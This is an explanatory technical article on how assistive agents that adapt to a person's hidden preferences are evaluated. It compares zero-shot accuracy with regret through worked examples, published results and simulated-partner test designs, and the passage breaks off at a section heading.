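# Regret and zero-shot accuracy as objectives for assistants that must adapt to a person

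## An assistant that does not know what its user wants

An assistive agent is a robot or program that helps a person reach their own goal. It usually starts without fully knowing that goal, because people have many preferences they have never written down and could not easily put into words. The agent has to work from what it learned beforehand about other people and what this person does now. Researchers judge such agents mainly by zero-shot performance and regret. Zero-shot performance is how well the agent serves people it has never met, on average. Regret is how much worse off a particular person is with this agent than with the best possible assistant for that person. The term comes from online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions as evidence arrives.

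### Loading a cupboard

A small household task shows the difficulty. A person picks up an object, a robot puts it somewhere in a cupboard, and the person moves it if the robot chose the wrong place. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task in simulation. In the paper's illustration, the robot misplaces a blue object, the person moves it to the bottom shelf, and the robot then puts the next blue object there without help. An episode is one run of the task, from the first object to the last.

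A robot putting away dishes can't tell from the cupboard alone where a dish belongs. One household sorts by material and another by size, and both are right. The robot should therefore act differently for different people, even when the shelves and the dish are the same, and it has to get the missing information from the person. A correction supplies some of that information, but it requires the person to make a move that a better-informed robot would have spared them.

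### Preference, history and return

The hidden quantity is the preference θ (theta), the numbers that specify how much a person values each outcome. In the cupboard, θ can be a table with a row for each object and a column for each place, and high numbers mark where the person would like each object to go. The largest cupboard that Newman and colleagues simulated has 25 objects and 25 places, so its table has 625 entries. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a world modelled on the game Minecraft. Here θ is instead the complete plan of the house, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible. They suggest that θ for a coding assistant could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

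Researchers call this problem an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The idea originated in two papers. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described the "hidden-goal Markov decision process", in which the person is part of the environment and behaves in a fixed way for each goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player, who may accept a lower reward now to teach the assistant something useful for later.

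The assistant starts with some idea of the population its users come from, represented by the distribution P(θ). Newman and colleagues built an artificial population by drawing 1,000 training preferences from clusters around four typical ones, so the simulated people fall into loose groups with similar tastes. Real partners differ in more than taste. The simulated patients in *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a set of care tasks such as feeding and tooth brushing, differ in their disabilities and habits of movement as well as their preferences.

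During the task the assistant also accumulates an interaction history, written hₜ, which holds every state of the cupboard and every action by either party up to step t:

hₜ = (s₁, a₁ᴴ, a₁ᴿ, s₂, a₂ᴴ, a₂ᴿ, …, sₜ)

Here s is a state, aᴴ is a human action (a pick or a correction) and aᴿ is a robot action. A policy π is a rule that turns such a history into the robot's next action. It may use the history in any way, but it cannot use θ, which the robot never sees.

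One standard way to use the history is to keep a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible preference, and to update it by Bayes' rule after every human action:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · p(a | s, θ) / N

The new belief in θ is the old belief multiplied by the probability that a person with preference θ would have acted this way, rescaled by N so that the beliefs add up to 1. Suppose that 80% of people want blue dishes on the bottom shelf and 20% want them on the top, and that people put a dish on the shelf they want 95% of the time. If a person moves a blue dish from the bottom shelf to the top, the belief that they prefer the top shelf rises from 0.20 to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83.

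The probability p(a | s, θ) is a model of human behaviour, and the choice of model can determine whether the assistant learns what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case with two possible block structures. A person working alone would have to put the next block at the side for one structure, while for the other the side and the top would work equally well. The person puts the block at the side. A robot that models people as if they were working alone can raise its belief in the side-only structure from b to no more than 2b / (1 + b). If b was 0.2, the belief rises to one third at most, and the robot finishes the wrong structure whatever the person does. A robot that treats the move as a deliberate hint can identify the right structure in one step, at least in the class of games the paper analyses.

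What remains is to score the outcome. The return of a policy π with a person whose preference is θ is

V(π, θ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, as this person would value it. In words: let the assistant work with this person up to the horizon T, add up the rewards, and average over whatever is left to chance. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 every step counts equally.

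### Scoring over everyone and scoring for one person

Zero-shot performance is the average of the return over the population, for people the assistant has never trained with:

Z(π) = Σ P(θ) · V(π, θ), summed over all θ

Each kind of person counts toward the average in proportion to how common it is. In practice, an evaluator samples partners, keeps them out of training and takes the plain mean over them, as Hinckeldey and colleagues do with their simulated patients. When every action is either right or wrong, evaluators often report zero-shot accuracy instead, which is the share of the assistant's actions that are right.

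Regret keeps θ fixed and subtracts:

Regret(π, θ) = V(c, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here c is the comparator, the policy against which the evaluator measures the assistant. Regret is the value the comparator would have obtained with this person minus the value the assistant obtained. Fern and colleagues use an oracle that knows the person's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair of fixed policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, that would have been best in hindsight over the whole run of rounds. The choice of comparator can change the regret considerably.

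The toy population from the belief example illustrates the two scores. The robot must place ten blue dishes. Each correct placement earns 1, each wrong one earns 0, and γ = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, people now make no mistakes when they correct the robot. A fixed robot always uses the bottom shelf. A copying robot starts with the bottom shelf and, after a correction, uses the shelf the person moved the dish to. The comparator is given the person's preference and earns 10.

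| | Fixed robot | Copying robot |
|---|---|---|
| First placement correct (share of people) | 80% | 80% |
| Return with a bottom-shelf person | 10 | 10 |
| Return with a top-shelf person | 0 | 9 |
| Average return over the population | 8 | 9.8 |
| Regret with a bottom-shelf person | 0 | 0 |
| Regret with a top-shelf person | 10 | 1 |

The two robots are indistinguishable on the first dish. By the end of the episode, a person who wants dishes on the top shelf would have moved ten dishes with one robot and only one dish with the other.

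In this example regret is the number of corrections. It is a similar count in a model that Fern and colleagues analyse, where the assistant offers help before each step, such as a shortcut to a folder on a computer. The person always accepts a good offer, which earns a reward of 1, and a bad offer earns 0. The oracle makes a good offer every time, so the assistant's regret equals the number of offers that the person declines.

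They also prove that this number can stay small even when there are many possible goals. Suppose the assistant starts by treating all goals as equally likely, and always makes the offer that would suit the largest share of the goals still consistent with the person's behaviour. Every refusal then rules out at least half of those goals. With 1,024 possible goals, the person declines at most ten offers in an episode, however long it lasts. The proof assumes that the person never turns down good help and that their choices always fit the goal, which will not always be true of real users.

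### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

The copying robot's average return in the table is 9.8 because it learns from a correction during the evaluation, after the first dish. Some researchers would not call that zero-shot. The term has at least three meanings in the literature.

The strictest meaning of "zero-shot" is *no contact*, where the assistant has never interacted with the partner. Zero-shot coordination uses the term in a similar sense. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) formalised this problem, in which separate designers build agents for a cooperative game without agreeing on any conventions, and the agents then meet and play together once. In the paper's simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If both strangers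 pick at random among the nine, they average 1/9. If both choose the tenth, they get 0.9 every time, and they can both single it out because it is the only lever with a different reward. Agents that trained only with copies of themselves settled on a lever worth 1 and then failed with partners from other training runs.

Even here, "no contact" does not rule out all adaptation. Partners in a long game have time to observe each other, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) allows agents to adapt to what they observe, provided they do so within the episode. In the cupboard example, a strict no-contact score covers only the first dish, and both toy robots get 80%.

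Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken's work in 2005. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) made it a formal challenge, using the example of a pick-up football match, where a good player joins strangers, sees who is strong and who is weak, and finds a useful role.

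In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must learn about its teammates during play. Hu and colleagues cite this as one difference from their own problem, zero-shot coordination, in which there is no time to update a policy after training. Hinckeldey and colleagues instead treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork without adaptation. An agent given a practice session before the evaluation would fit neither category. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) calls that arrangement few-shot teamwork.

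In a second usage, "zero-shot" means *no retraining*. The evaluator freezes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but lets the model read what has happened so far. Newman and colleagues report zero-shot accuracy in this sense. Their network takes in a history of up to 50 entries, including the person's earlier corrections. Without this history, the prediction task has no single right answer, because two people with different preferences can pick up the same dish in front of the same shelves and want it in different places. But the history may already have told the assistant something about the person, so the resulting accuracy does not measure how well it places the first dish.

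An assistant with frozen weights can still adapt a good deal to its user. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained once built the walls of a house too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. The copying robot has no weights to retrain, yet it gets 98% of the ten dishes right on average over the population, and 100% if the first dish is not counted.

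The third usage is *one episode*. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, consider people who face a problem for the first time, such as an architect designing a house for new clients. The architect has a goal but cannot spell it out, and there are no earlier episodes from which to infer it, so the assistant must work out the goal while the design is under way. De Peuter and Kaski call this zero-shot assistance. They point out that in zero-shot coordination everyone knows the reward function, so an agent is uncertain about how its partner will play, not what its partner wants.

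Their assistant only gives advice, of the form "have you considered doing this?", and the person stays in charge. It has two unknowns to infer, the person's reward function and any biases that lead the person to turn down good advice. In their model the person first thinks of an action a, then hears the suggestion a′, and switches with probability

p(a → a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

where Q is how good the person believes an action to be and β is how reliably the person picks the better of two options. If β is 1 and the suggestion looks better by 2 units, the person accepts it about 88% of the time. If the two look equally good, the person accepts half the time. A refusal is therefore ambiguous, since the suggestion may be bad for this person or the person may have misjudged it. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour alone cannot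 always separate the two.

The assistant handles this by planning ahead over many hypothetical people, each with their own goal and biases. Advice that some of them would accept and others would refuse has extra value, because the user's reaction reveals which kind of person they are. De Peuter and Kaski tested the method with simulated users on planning a day trip and managing inventory under uncertain demand. It earned more cumulative reward than baselines that first elicited the user's preferences and then took over the decisions. An assistant that inferred the user's biases also did better than one that ignored them.

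Their score adds up reward over the whole episode, so early mistakes count. An assistant does well on it largely by learning quickly about one person, which also keeps regret low, even though the score's name resembles zero-shot coordination. Anyone comparing published zero-shot figures has to check what the assistant had seen of its partner before scoring began and what it could learn during scoring.

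The toy robots are easy to rank because the copying robot is never worse for anyone, but most real choices are harder. Developers can put time and computing power into improving the assistant's first guess for a typical household, or into helping it learn more from each correction in an unusual one. A person who prefers the top shelf may have good reason to want the second, even if the first gives better results on average across the population. The choice depends on whether the assistant should be good for people in general at the start or for this person over time.

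## When accuracy and regret agree and when they diverge

Developers who want an assistant to serve one person well over time often say they are minimising regret, but then report accuracy. Newman and colleagues do this for the cupboard robot, explaining that regret is relative to a specific preference, while accuracy lets them compare environments. They add that accuracy is "inversely correlated with regret". The relationship is stronger than that under some conditions, where accuracy and regret measure the same quantity on different scales. Under other conditions, the more accurate of two assistants has the higher regret.

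### An exact conversion

Suppose that every right action earns 1 and every wrong action earns 0, without discounting, and that some comparator would be right every time with this person. Suppose also that an error has no effect on later steps. If pₜ is the probability that the assistant's action at step t is right, the comparator earns 1 at that step and the assistant earns pₜ on average. Regret over T steps is then

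Regret = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_T) = T · (1 − mean accuracy)

An assistant that averages 90% accuracy over 200 actions has a regret of 20 against a comparator that is always right. If the comparator is right only a fraction q of the time, regret over T actions is T · (q − mean accuracy). A less accurate comparator therefore lowers every assistant's regret by the same amount.

The cupboard task nearly meets these conditions. The person corrects each wrong placement at once, so the cupboard is in the same state after an error as after a right placement. The condition that all errors count equally is less certain to hold, because θ can represent a person who dislikes one wrong shelf more than another. The conversion is exact only if the evaluator gives every correction the same penalty.

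Published results match the formula closely. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, simulated personal agents that choose among 60 software tools on a user's behalf. Several ordering services could supply a cappuccino, for example, but the user has a favourite. The agent scores 1 for choosing the tool the user wanted and 0 for any other. One agent, a language model with no record of the user, chose correctly in 23.9% of test requests. The formula gives a regret of 500 × 0.761 = 380.5 over 500 rounds, and the measured regret was 377.2. The two differ slightly because the accuracy was measured on a separate set of requests.

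That agent never learned anything about its user, so its accuracy was about the same in every round. For an assistant that learns, zero-shot accuracy in the strict sense, before any contact with the user, determines only the first term of the regret sum. If p₁ is 0.8 and the assistant takes 100 actions, its regret can be anywhere from 0.2 to 99.2. Newman and colleagues average zero-shot accuracy over whole episodes, so it determines the regret of one episode, but their tests of adaptation run for 20 episodes.

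### Average regret ranks assistants as average return does

A more general result holds even when errors have different costs and affect later steps. Take the average regret over the population, weighting each preference by how common it is:

Σ P(θ) · [V(c, θ) − V(π, θ)] = Σ P(θ) · V(c, θ) − Z(π)

The first term on the right is the comparator's average return. It does not depend on the assistant's policy π, so it is the same for every assistant under test. Raising an assistant's average return by one unit therefore lowers its average regret by one unit, and both measures rank assistants in the same order. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for ad hoc teamwork. Its comparator is the best response, the policy that obtains the highest possible return with a given partner, and that return depends only on the partner and the task.

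The toy robots have average returns of 8 and 9.8 and average regrets of 2 and 0.2. For each robot, the two add up to the comparator's 10, so ranking assistants by average regret doesn't require a comparator. A comparator is still needed to measure how much room for improvement remains.

The identity also lets us check published results. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on ambiguous requests. A model may ask a simulated user up to five clarifying questions before it commits to one meaning. It earns 1 for the right meaning and loses reward for the text it generates and for unhelpful questions. The paper measures regret against a planner that works with the same possible meanings and questions. A model's average reward and average regret should add up to the planner's average reward. The sum is between 0.995 and 0.999 for 15 of the 16 model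 settings, but 0.897 for K2-V2, so K2-V2's two averages can't cover the same dialogues with the same planner score.

Small deviations in the comparator's score can change a close ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a slightly higher reward than GPT 4.1 (0.6586 against 0.6584), but GPT 4.1 has the lower regret (0.3373 against 0.3395). This reversal comes from noise in the comparator's score and would be impossible if that score were identical for both models. The two models are effectively tied.

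Accuracy and regret really disagree only when the measures differ in some further way. The evaluator may score a different stretch of the interaction, or count errors equally when some are more serious than others. The evaluator may also rescale each person's regret before averaging, or look at the worst-served partner instead of the average, as Wang and colleagues do when they train against worst-case regret.

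### How long the interaction lasts

Suppose two assistants work with the same person over many episodes of equal length. Assistant A is right 80% of the time and never improves. Assistant B starts at 50% accuracy, and its error rate falls by a fifth with each episode. After n episodes, A's error rates add up to 0.2n and B's to 2.5 · (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| Episode | A's error rate | B's error rate | A's running total | B's running total |
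|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.84 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.40 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 2.47 |

B makes fewer errors than A from the sixth episode on, but because of its poor start, its total stays higher until the twelfth. With ten placements per episode, the person has made 22 corrections for A and about 23 for B after 11 episodes, and 24 for A and about 23 for B after 12. B's total never exceeds 25 corrections, while A's grows without limit. A still ranks higher on zero-shot accuracy, regardless of how many episodes there are.

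Discounting later episodes delays the crossover, and if the discount factor γ per episode is below about 0.88, B never catches up. Preference drift can also keep B behind. In one test, Newman and colleagues change the simulated person's preference after ten episodes. If B had to start again from 50% every ten episodes, it would accumulate regret of 2.23 in each block against A's 2.00, and A would stay ahead indefinitely.

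In Gan and colleagues' results, one agent had higher test accuracy than another but also higher regret. Both agents learn which tool each user prefers. One tracks each tool's success rate and uses the best so far. The other uses a method for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to discover. This method adds a bonus for tools the agent has tried less often. With Qwen3-30B as the underlying language model and users who had one fixed favourite in each domain, the bandit agent ended with a test accuracy of 84.3%, against 82.5% for the other agent. Its regret over the 500 rounds was also higher, at 135.7 against 126.3, presumably because it spent more of the early rounds trying out different tools.

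If both agents kept their final accuracy, the bandit agent would make 1.8 fewer errors per hundred rounds, and the two agents' regret would be equal after roughly 520 more rounds. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, the same calculation gives about 15,000 rounds. The accuracies in that case are 86.9% and 86.8%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs, so the bandit agent might never catch up. Gan and colleagues write that the bandit agent has the lowest regret in every setting, but their tables contradict this for users with a fixed favourite. The bandit agent did better on both regret and accuracy when users' choices varied from one request to the next.

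Final accuracy does not count the errors an agent makes while learning. For the bandit agent's final accuracy of 84.3%, the conversion formula gives a regret of 78.5, but the actual regret was 57 higher. The agent's mean accuracy over the whole run was only 72.9%, which converts exactly to its regret.

### What each error costs

Suppose two agents each take 100 actions for a person. The first makes ten errors that each add 1 to its regret, such as putting a plate on the wrong shelf. The second makes two errors that each add 10, such as letting a wine glass fall and break. The second agent is more accurate (98% versus 90%) but has twice the regret (20 versus 10).

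*Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) states the general rule as the regret decomposition lemma:

Regret = Σ Δₐ · Nₐ, summed over all actions a

Here Δₐ is the gap in average reward between the best action and action a, and Nₐ is the expected number of times the agent chooses a. Accuracy depends only on the counts Nₐ. If every wrong action has a gap of 1, the sum equals the expected number of errors, and regret and accuracy can again be converted exactly into each other.

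The lemma applies to bandit problems, where an action's gap does not depend on what the agent did before. In many tasks the gap does depend on earlier actions, and an evaluator can then score each action by all the costs that follow from it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) does this for language models that work with an unreliable partner. In each of 324 scenarios, the model decides three times whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or take over. Chu and Huang specify every probability and cost, so they can calculate the expected total cost of each choice, assuming the model makes the best choices afterwards. The regret of a choice is its expected total cost minus the lowest expected total cost available.

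In one scenario, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But a double reservation reveals only whether at least one route worked, so the model learns less about whom to trust later. Over all three decisions, the double reservation costs 9.282 and the single adviser 8.681, so a score based on immediate cost would favor the worse choice.

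Errors in these scenarios also differ in size. In one, six of the seven models chose a test that added 0.30 to the total but saved only 0.046 later, which raised the expected total from 10.009 to 10.262. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 helped with the wrong part of an assembly process, which raised the expected total from 12.385 to 14.313. Each choice counts as one error, but the second increase is more than seven times as large as the first.

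Accuracy and regret can rank two models in opposite orders. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the best choice 93.2% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.1%, but Gemini had more regret. Chu and Huang express regret as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst available choices. Gemini's average regret was 3.72% and DeepSeek's was 1.19%. When Gemini chose wrong, it lost on average roughly half of that difference, while DeepSeek lost about an eighth. These ratios are approximate because Chu and Huang average accuracy and regret in slightly different ways. The 95% confidence intervals for the two models overlap on accuracy but not on regret, so the evidence that DeepSeek has less regret is stronger than the evidence that Gemini is more accurate.

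An assistant can also incur regret without making an error. In the clarification test, Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning in 79.5% of dialogues and GPT 4.1 in 79.3%, yet their regrets were 0.557 and 0.337. Llama generated more text and asked more unhelpful questions, and each accounts for about half of the difference. The gap is much larger for K2-Think V2, which succeeded in 74.5% of dialogues, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Flash in its reasoning mode, but had a regret of 5.23 against DeepSeek's 0.39. The penalty for K2-Think's generated text was 4.58 per dialogue, when a right answer is worth 1. The size of these differences depends on how heavily Ta and colleagues penalize text, and with no penalty most of K2-Think's regret would disappear.

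### When accuracy describes a signal and not an action

Some accuracy figures describe a component whose output the assistant uses to make decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) study robots that a person steers with brain signals. At each step, a decoder guesses the person's goal from these signals. A planner combines the guesses so far and moves the robot toward the most likely goal. Regret is how much farther the robot is from the target than it would be with a planner that knows the goal, summed over all steps.

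A planner can recover from frequent errors if they are scattered, because the right goal stands out after enough guesses, but not if two goals produce the same pattern of guesses. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals. One decoder always recognises eight of them but responds identically to the other two. Its accuracy is 90%, and the planner heads for the wrong goal in an average of 60 steps out of 600, with no improvement over time. Another decoder is right only 50% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine goals. Under a bound proved by Kim and colleagues, the planner's expected number of wrong steps with this decoder is at most 31.5, however long the task lasts.

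In general, regret stays below a fixed limit if every pair of goals produces different patterns of guesses, and grows in proportion to time if any pair produces the same pattern. The proof of this result assumes that the person's goal stays the same, that successive guesses are independent given the goal, and that the robot's actions do not affect the signal. Real brain signals are correlated over time, which makes learning from repeated guesses slower.

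In a simulation with four goals, Kim and colleagues compared five decoders that were all exactly 50% accurate. Regret after 600 steps ranged from 22.7 to 162.6, a 7.2-fold difference. They also report a 9.6-fold difference in regret between two decoders for one person's recorded brain activity, each of which had correctly identified 20 of 57 validation trials. That comparison is weaker evidence because the decoders' accuracies were 48.3% and 34.7% on the separate recordings used to measure regret, so choosing the more accurate decoder on those recordings would also have meant choosing the better one.

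Accuracy still helped predict regret in the larger comparisons. It explained about 70% of the variation in regret across 17 image classifiers that stood in for decoders, and 66% across 130 conditions with four kinds of signal, from a dataset for controlling prosthetic hands. A measure of how easily the decoder confuses each pair of goals raised these figures to 89% and 76%. When all the decoders used muscle signals alone, accuracy was the better guide, and its rank correlation with regret was −0.75 across the full set of 440 conditions. Decoders that use the same signal tend to confuse the same goals, so the more accurate one is usually also better for the planner. Accuracy is a less reliable guide when the decoders use different kinds of information.

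A similar gap appears in the training of language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which predicts which responses people would prefer. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it.

### Comparing tasks and people of different sizes

Newman and colleagues chose accuracy partly so that they could compare environments. Their best network reached 77.1%, 67.3% and 41.2% in cupboards with 5, 10 and 25 places. These figures are not directly comparable, since a random guess is right far more often with 5 places than with 25. The usual correction for chance is

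corrected accuracy = (a − g) / (1 − g)

where a is the measured accuracy and g is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means always right.

The value of g depends on which places the guesser considers. If it picks among all L places, g is 1/L. But each place holds only one object, and there are as many objects as places, so a guesser that avoids occupied places does much better as the cupboard fills up. With five places, its chances are 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, because the last object has only one place to go. The average is 45.7% for five places, 29.3% for 10 and 15.3% for 25. This calculation assumes that the place the person wants is always still vacant.

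| Places | Accuracy | Corrections per episode | Corrected, guessing among all places | Corrected, guessing among vacant places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.1% | 1.1 | 71.4% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 3.3 | 63.7% | 53.8% |
| 25 | 41.2% | 14.7 | 38.8% | 30.6% |

The second correction is fairer here because the task description lets the robot see which places are occupied. This correction leaves the order unchanged but narrows the gap between the two smaller cupboards from 9.8 points to 4.1. Much of the apparent advantage in the smallest cupboard comes from placements that require little knowledge of the person.

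Corrected accuracy, 1 − (1 − a) / (1 − g), is the share of a guesser's regret that the assistant avoids. Ta and colleagues normalise regret similarly. They divide a model's regret on each request by the amount the planner gains over answering immediately, so a model scores 0 if it matches the planner and 1 if it matches an immediate answer.

Scaling regret separately for each request or person can change how agents rank, because it changes how much each request or person counts. Suppose one person has 100 dishes to put away and another has 5. Agent X makes ten errors with the first person and none with the second, while agent Y makes none with the first and two with the second. X's average regret is 5 and Y's is 1, so Y ranks higher when every dish counts equally. Measuring regret as a share of each person's dishes gives the two people equal weight, and X then ranks higher, with an average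 of 5% to Y's 20%. Accuracy has the same ambiguity. Over all 105 dishes, X is right 90.5% of the time and Y 98.1%, but averaging the two people's accuracies gives X 95% and Y 80%.

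## Scoring the first encounter with unseen people

Any average over people depends on which people the evaluator includes. Developers can't try every new version of an agent on hundreds of real users, so most published zero-shot scores come from simulated partners, which are programs that stand in for people. A typical test has five steps:

1. Build a population of partners that differ in their preferences, habits or skill.
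2. Divide it into training partners and test partners, and keep the test partners out of later design decisions as well as out of training.
3. Train the agent with the training partners, then freeze its weights.
4. Pair the agent with each test partner for several episodes, in both roles if the roles differ.
5. Report the mean return, how much returns vary from partner to partner, and how uncertain the mean is.

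Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, follow this procedure in a cooking game for two agents, each of whom sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. Each candidate test partner likes or dislikes each of three kinds of action. In one group, for example, partners have a reward weight of either 20 or −30 for each of plating ingredients, washing plates and delivering dishes. Two possible weights for each of three actions give eight partners per group, and three groups give 24 candidates per kitchen. Yang and colleagues keep the 12 most varied and run five episodes with each partner in each of two starting positions, 120 episodes in all. The agent under test never trains with these partners or receives their reward weights.

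In a kitchen called Open, the paper's own agent scored 249.0 on average, with a standard error of 12.2, and the best of six competing agents scored 165.5. In a kitchen that forces the two cooks to pass items to each other, the top two scores were 25.4 and 24.0, with standard errors of 8.9 and 4.3, so the test could not show which of those two agents was better.

The precision of a mean return usually depends more on the number of partners than on the number of episodes. Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of 60 between partners and 60 between episodes with the same partner. With 12 partners and ten episodes each, the standard error is √(60²/12 + 60²/120), or 18.2. An evaluator who treats the 120 episodes as independent would report 7.7. Playing 100 episodes with each partner instead of ten lowers the correct standard error only to 17.4. This calculation applies when the 12 partners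 represent a larger population. If the evaluator cares only about those 12, the variation between them adds no uncertainty.

### Partners with preferences of their own

Developers have often produced partners by self-play, in which an agent learns a cooperative game by playing with copies of itself. Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, builds a pool of partners by repeating self-play from different random starting points and keeping half-trained versions, so the partners vary in style and skill. But every partner has learned to maximise the game's score, and people may want something else.

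Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, gave the partners preferences of their own. Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, rewards a partner for events in the game:

hidden reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Each φ records whether an event, such as picking up an onion, has just happened, and each weight w is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. Yu and colleagues draw the weights at random, then train a partner to maximise this hidden reward alongside a second agent that maximises the game's score. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers count the events in each partner's episodes and build the pool one partner at a time, always adding the one whose counts differ most from those already in it. The final pool has 36 partners, half with hidden preferences and half that pursue the game's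 score. The assistant trains with random members of this pool and has to work out from their actions what they are trying to do.

The tests used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In one kitchen the onions are close and the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more points per minute. Partners trained by Fictitious Co-Play all learned to make onion soup. An assistant trained with them kept adding onions to pots that its partner had begun to fill with tomatoes, which made a mixed soup that wasn't on order. With a scripted partner that only adds tomatoes, assistants trained by Fictitious Co-Play and two similar methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3 points per episode, while one trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 277.9.

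Hidden-Utility Self-Play lost most of its advantage when its partners were models trained to imitate recorded human players. In two of the three kitchens tested this way, it scored about the same as the best older method (160.0 against 161.8, and 107.4 against 108.8). Those kitchens offer only onions, and Yu and colleagues found that the imitation models reproduce only a narrow part of how people play. The scripted test, by contrast, suits their method. Its partners differ from every partner in the training pool, but the same researchers designed both groups around preferences for onions, tomatoes and dishes.

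Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would make a partner play that way. The reward can take any form, not just a weighted sum of a few events. The proof doesn't cover partners who change their behaviour in response to the assistant, as many people would.

### Simulated patients with stated preferences

Hinckeldey and colleagues built a much larger population for Assistax. They trained 630 simulated people for each of five care tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing an arm in bed, and lifting and repositioning a weak arm. Each simulated person learned the task together with a robot, for example by raising an arm so the robot could reach it. After training, they discarded the robots and kept the simulated people.

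Patients differ in how fast they want the robot to move, how hard they want it to press, and how much they mind being touched repeatedly. For speed and force, each has a preferred range from x_min to x_max. A value x inside the range earns the full preference reward of 1, and a value outside it earns

Pref(x) = exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

where c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. With the default speed range of 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second, a robot moving at 0.10 earns 1 and a robot moving at 0.18 earns 0.14. The reward also drops abruptly at the edge of the range, from 1 to 0.61. Each new touch after the first incurs a penalty. Every patient has weights for how much each preference matters, and these are rescaled so that the largest possible preference reward is the same for everyone.

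The test score is the population average Z, which weights every test patient equally. For the main experiment, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained the robot with the five patients who cared most about speed and tested it with the other 625. Returns were clearly lower with the unseen patients, and nearly all of the loss was in the preference reward. The robot could still do the tasks, but not the way the new patients liked.

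This gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more patients, or when training and test patients were both drawn at random from the same 630. The random split estimates how well a robot would do with a new patient from a familiar group. The ranked split is closer to what happens when a developer has worked with only one unusual kind of patient but sells the robot for use with all patients. Readers can therefore conclude little from a published gap unless the split is described.

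The robot doesn't have to discover these preferences, because its input at every step includes seven numbers for the patient's preferred ranges and weights. The network that Hinckeldey and colleagues trained for this test also has no memory, so it can't learn about a patient during the episode. The test therefore measures whether a robot can follow given preferences that differ from the five sets it trained on. That is a useful skill, but in the assistance problem defined earlier, the preference θ is hidden, and the main difficulty is inferring it.

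An evaluator could measure that difficulty by withholding the seven numbers, giving the robot a memory, and comparing its returns with those of a robot that still has them. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for robots that carry an object together. One robot has hidden physical limits, such as a joint that turns only slowly. A helper watches it work with another robot, infers the limits, and takes over on a new task. The helper did almost as well as one that had been told the true limits. Each of the three settings had between 172 and 2,665 possible sets of limits, but the final evaluation used only three per setting, so it is uncertain how widely the result holds.

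### Dividing by what each partner makes possible

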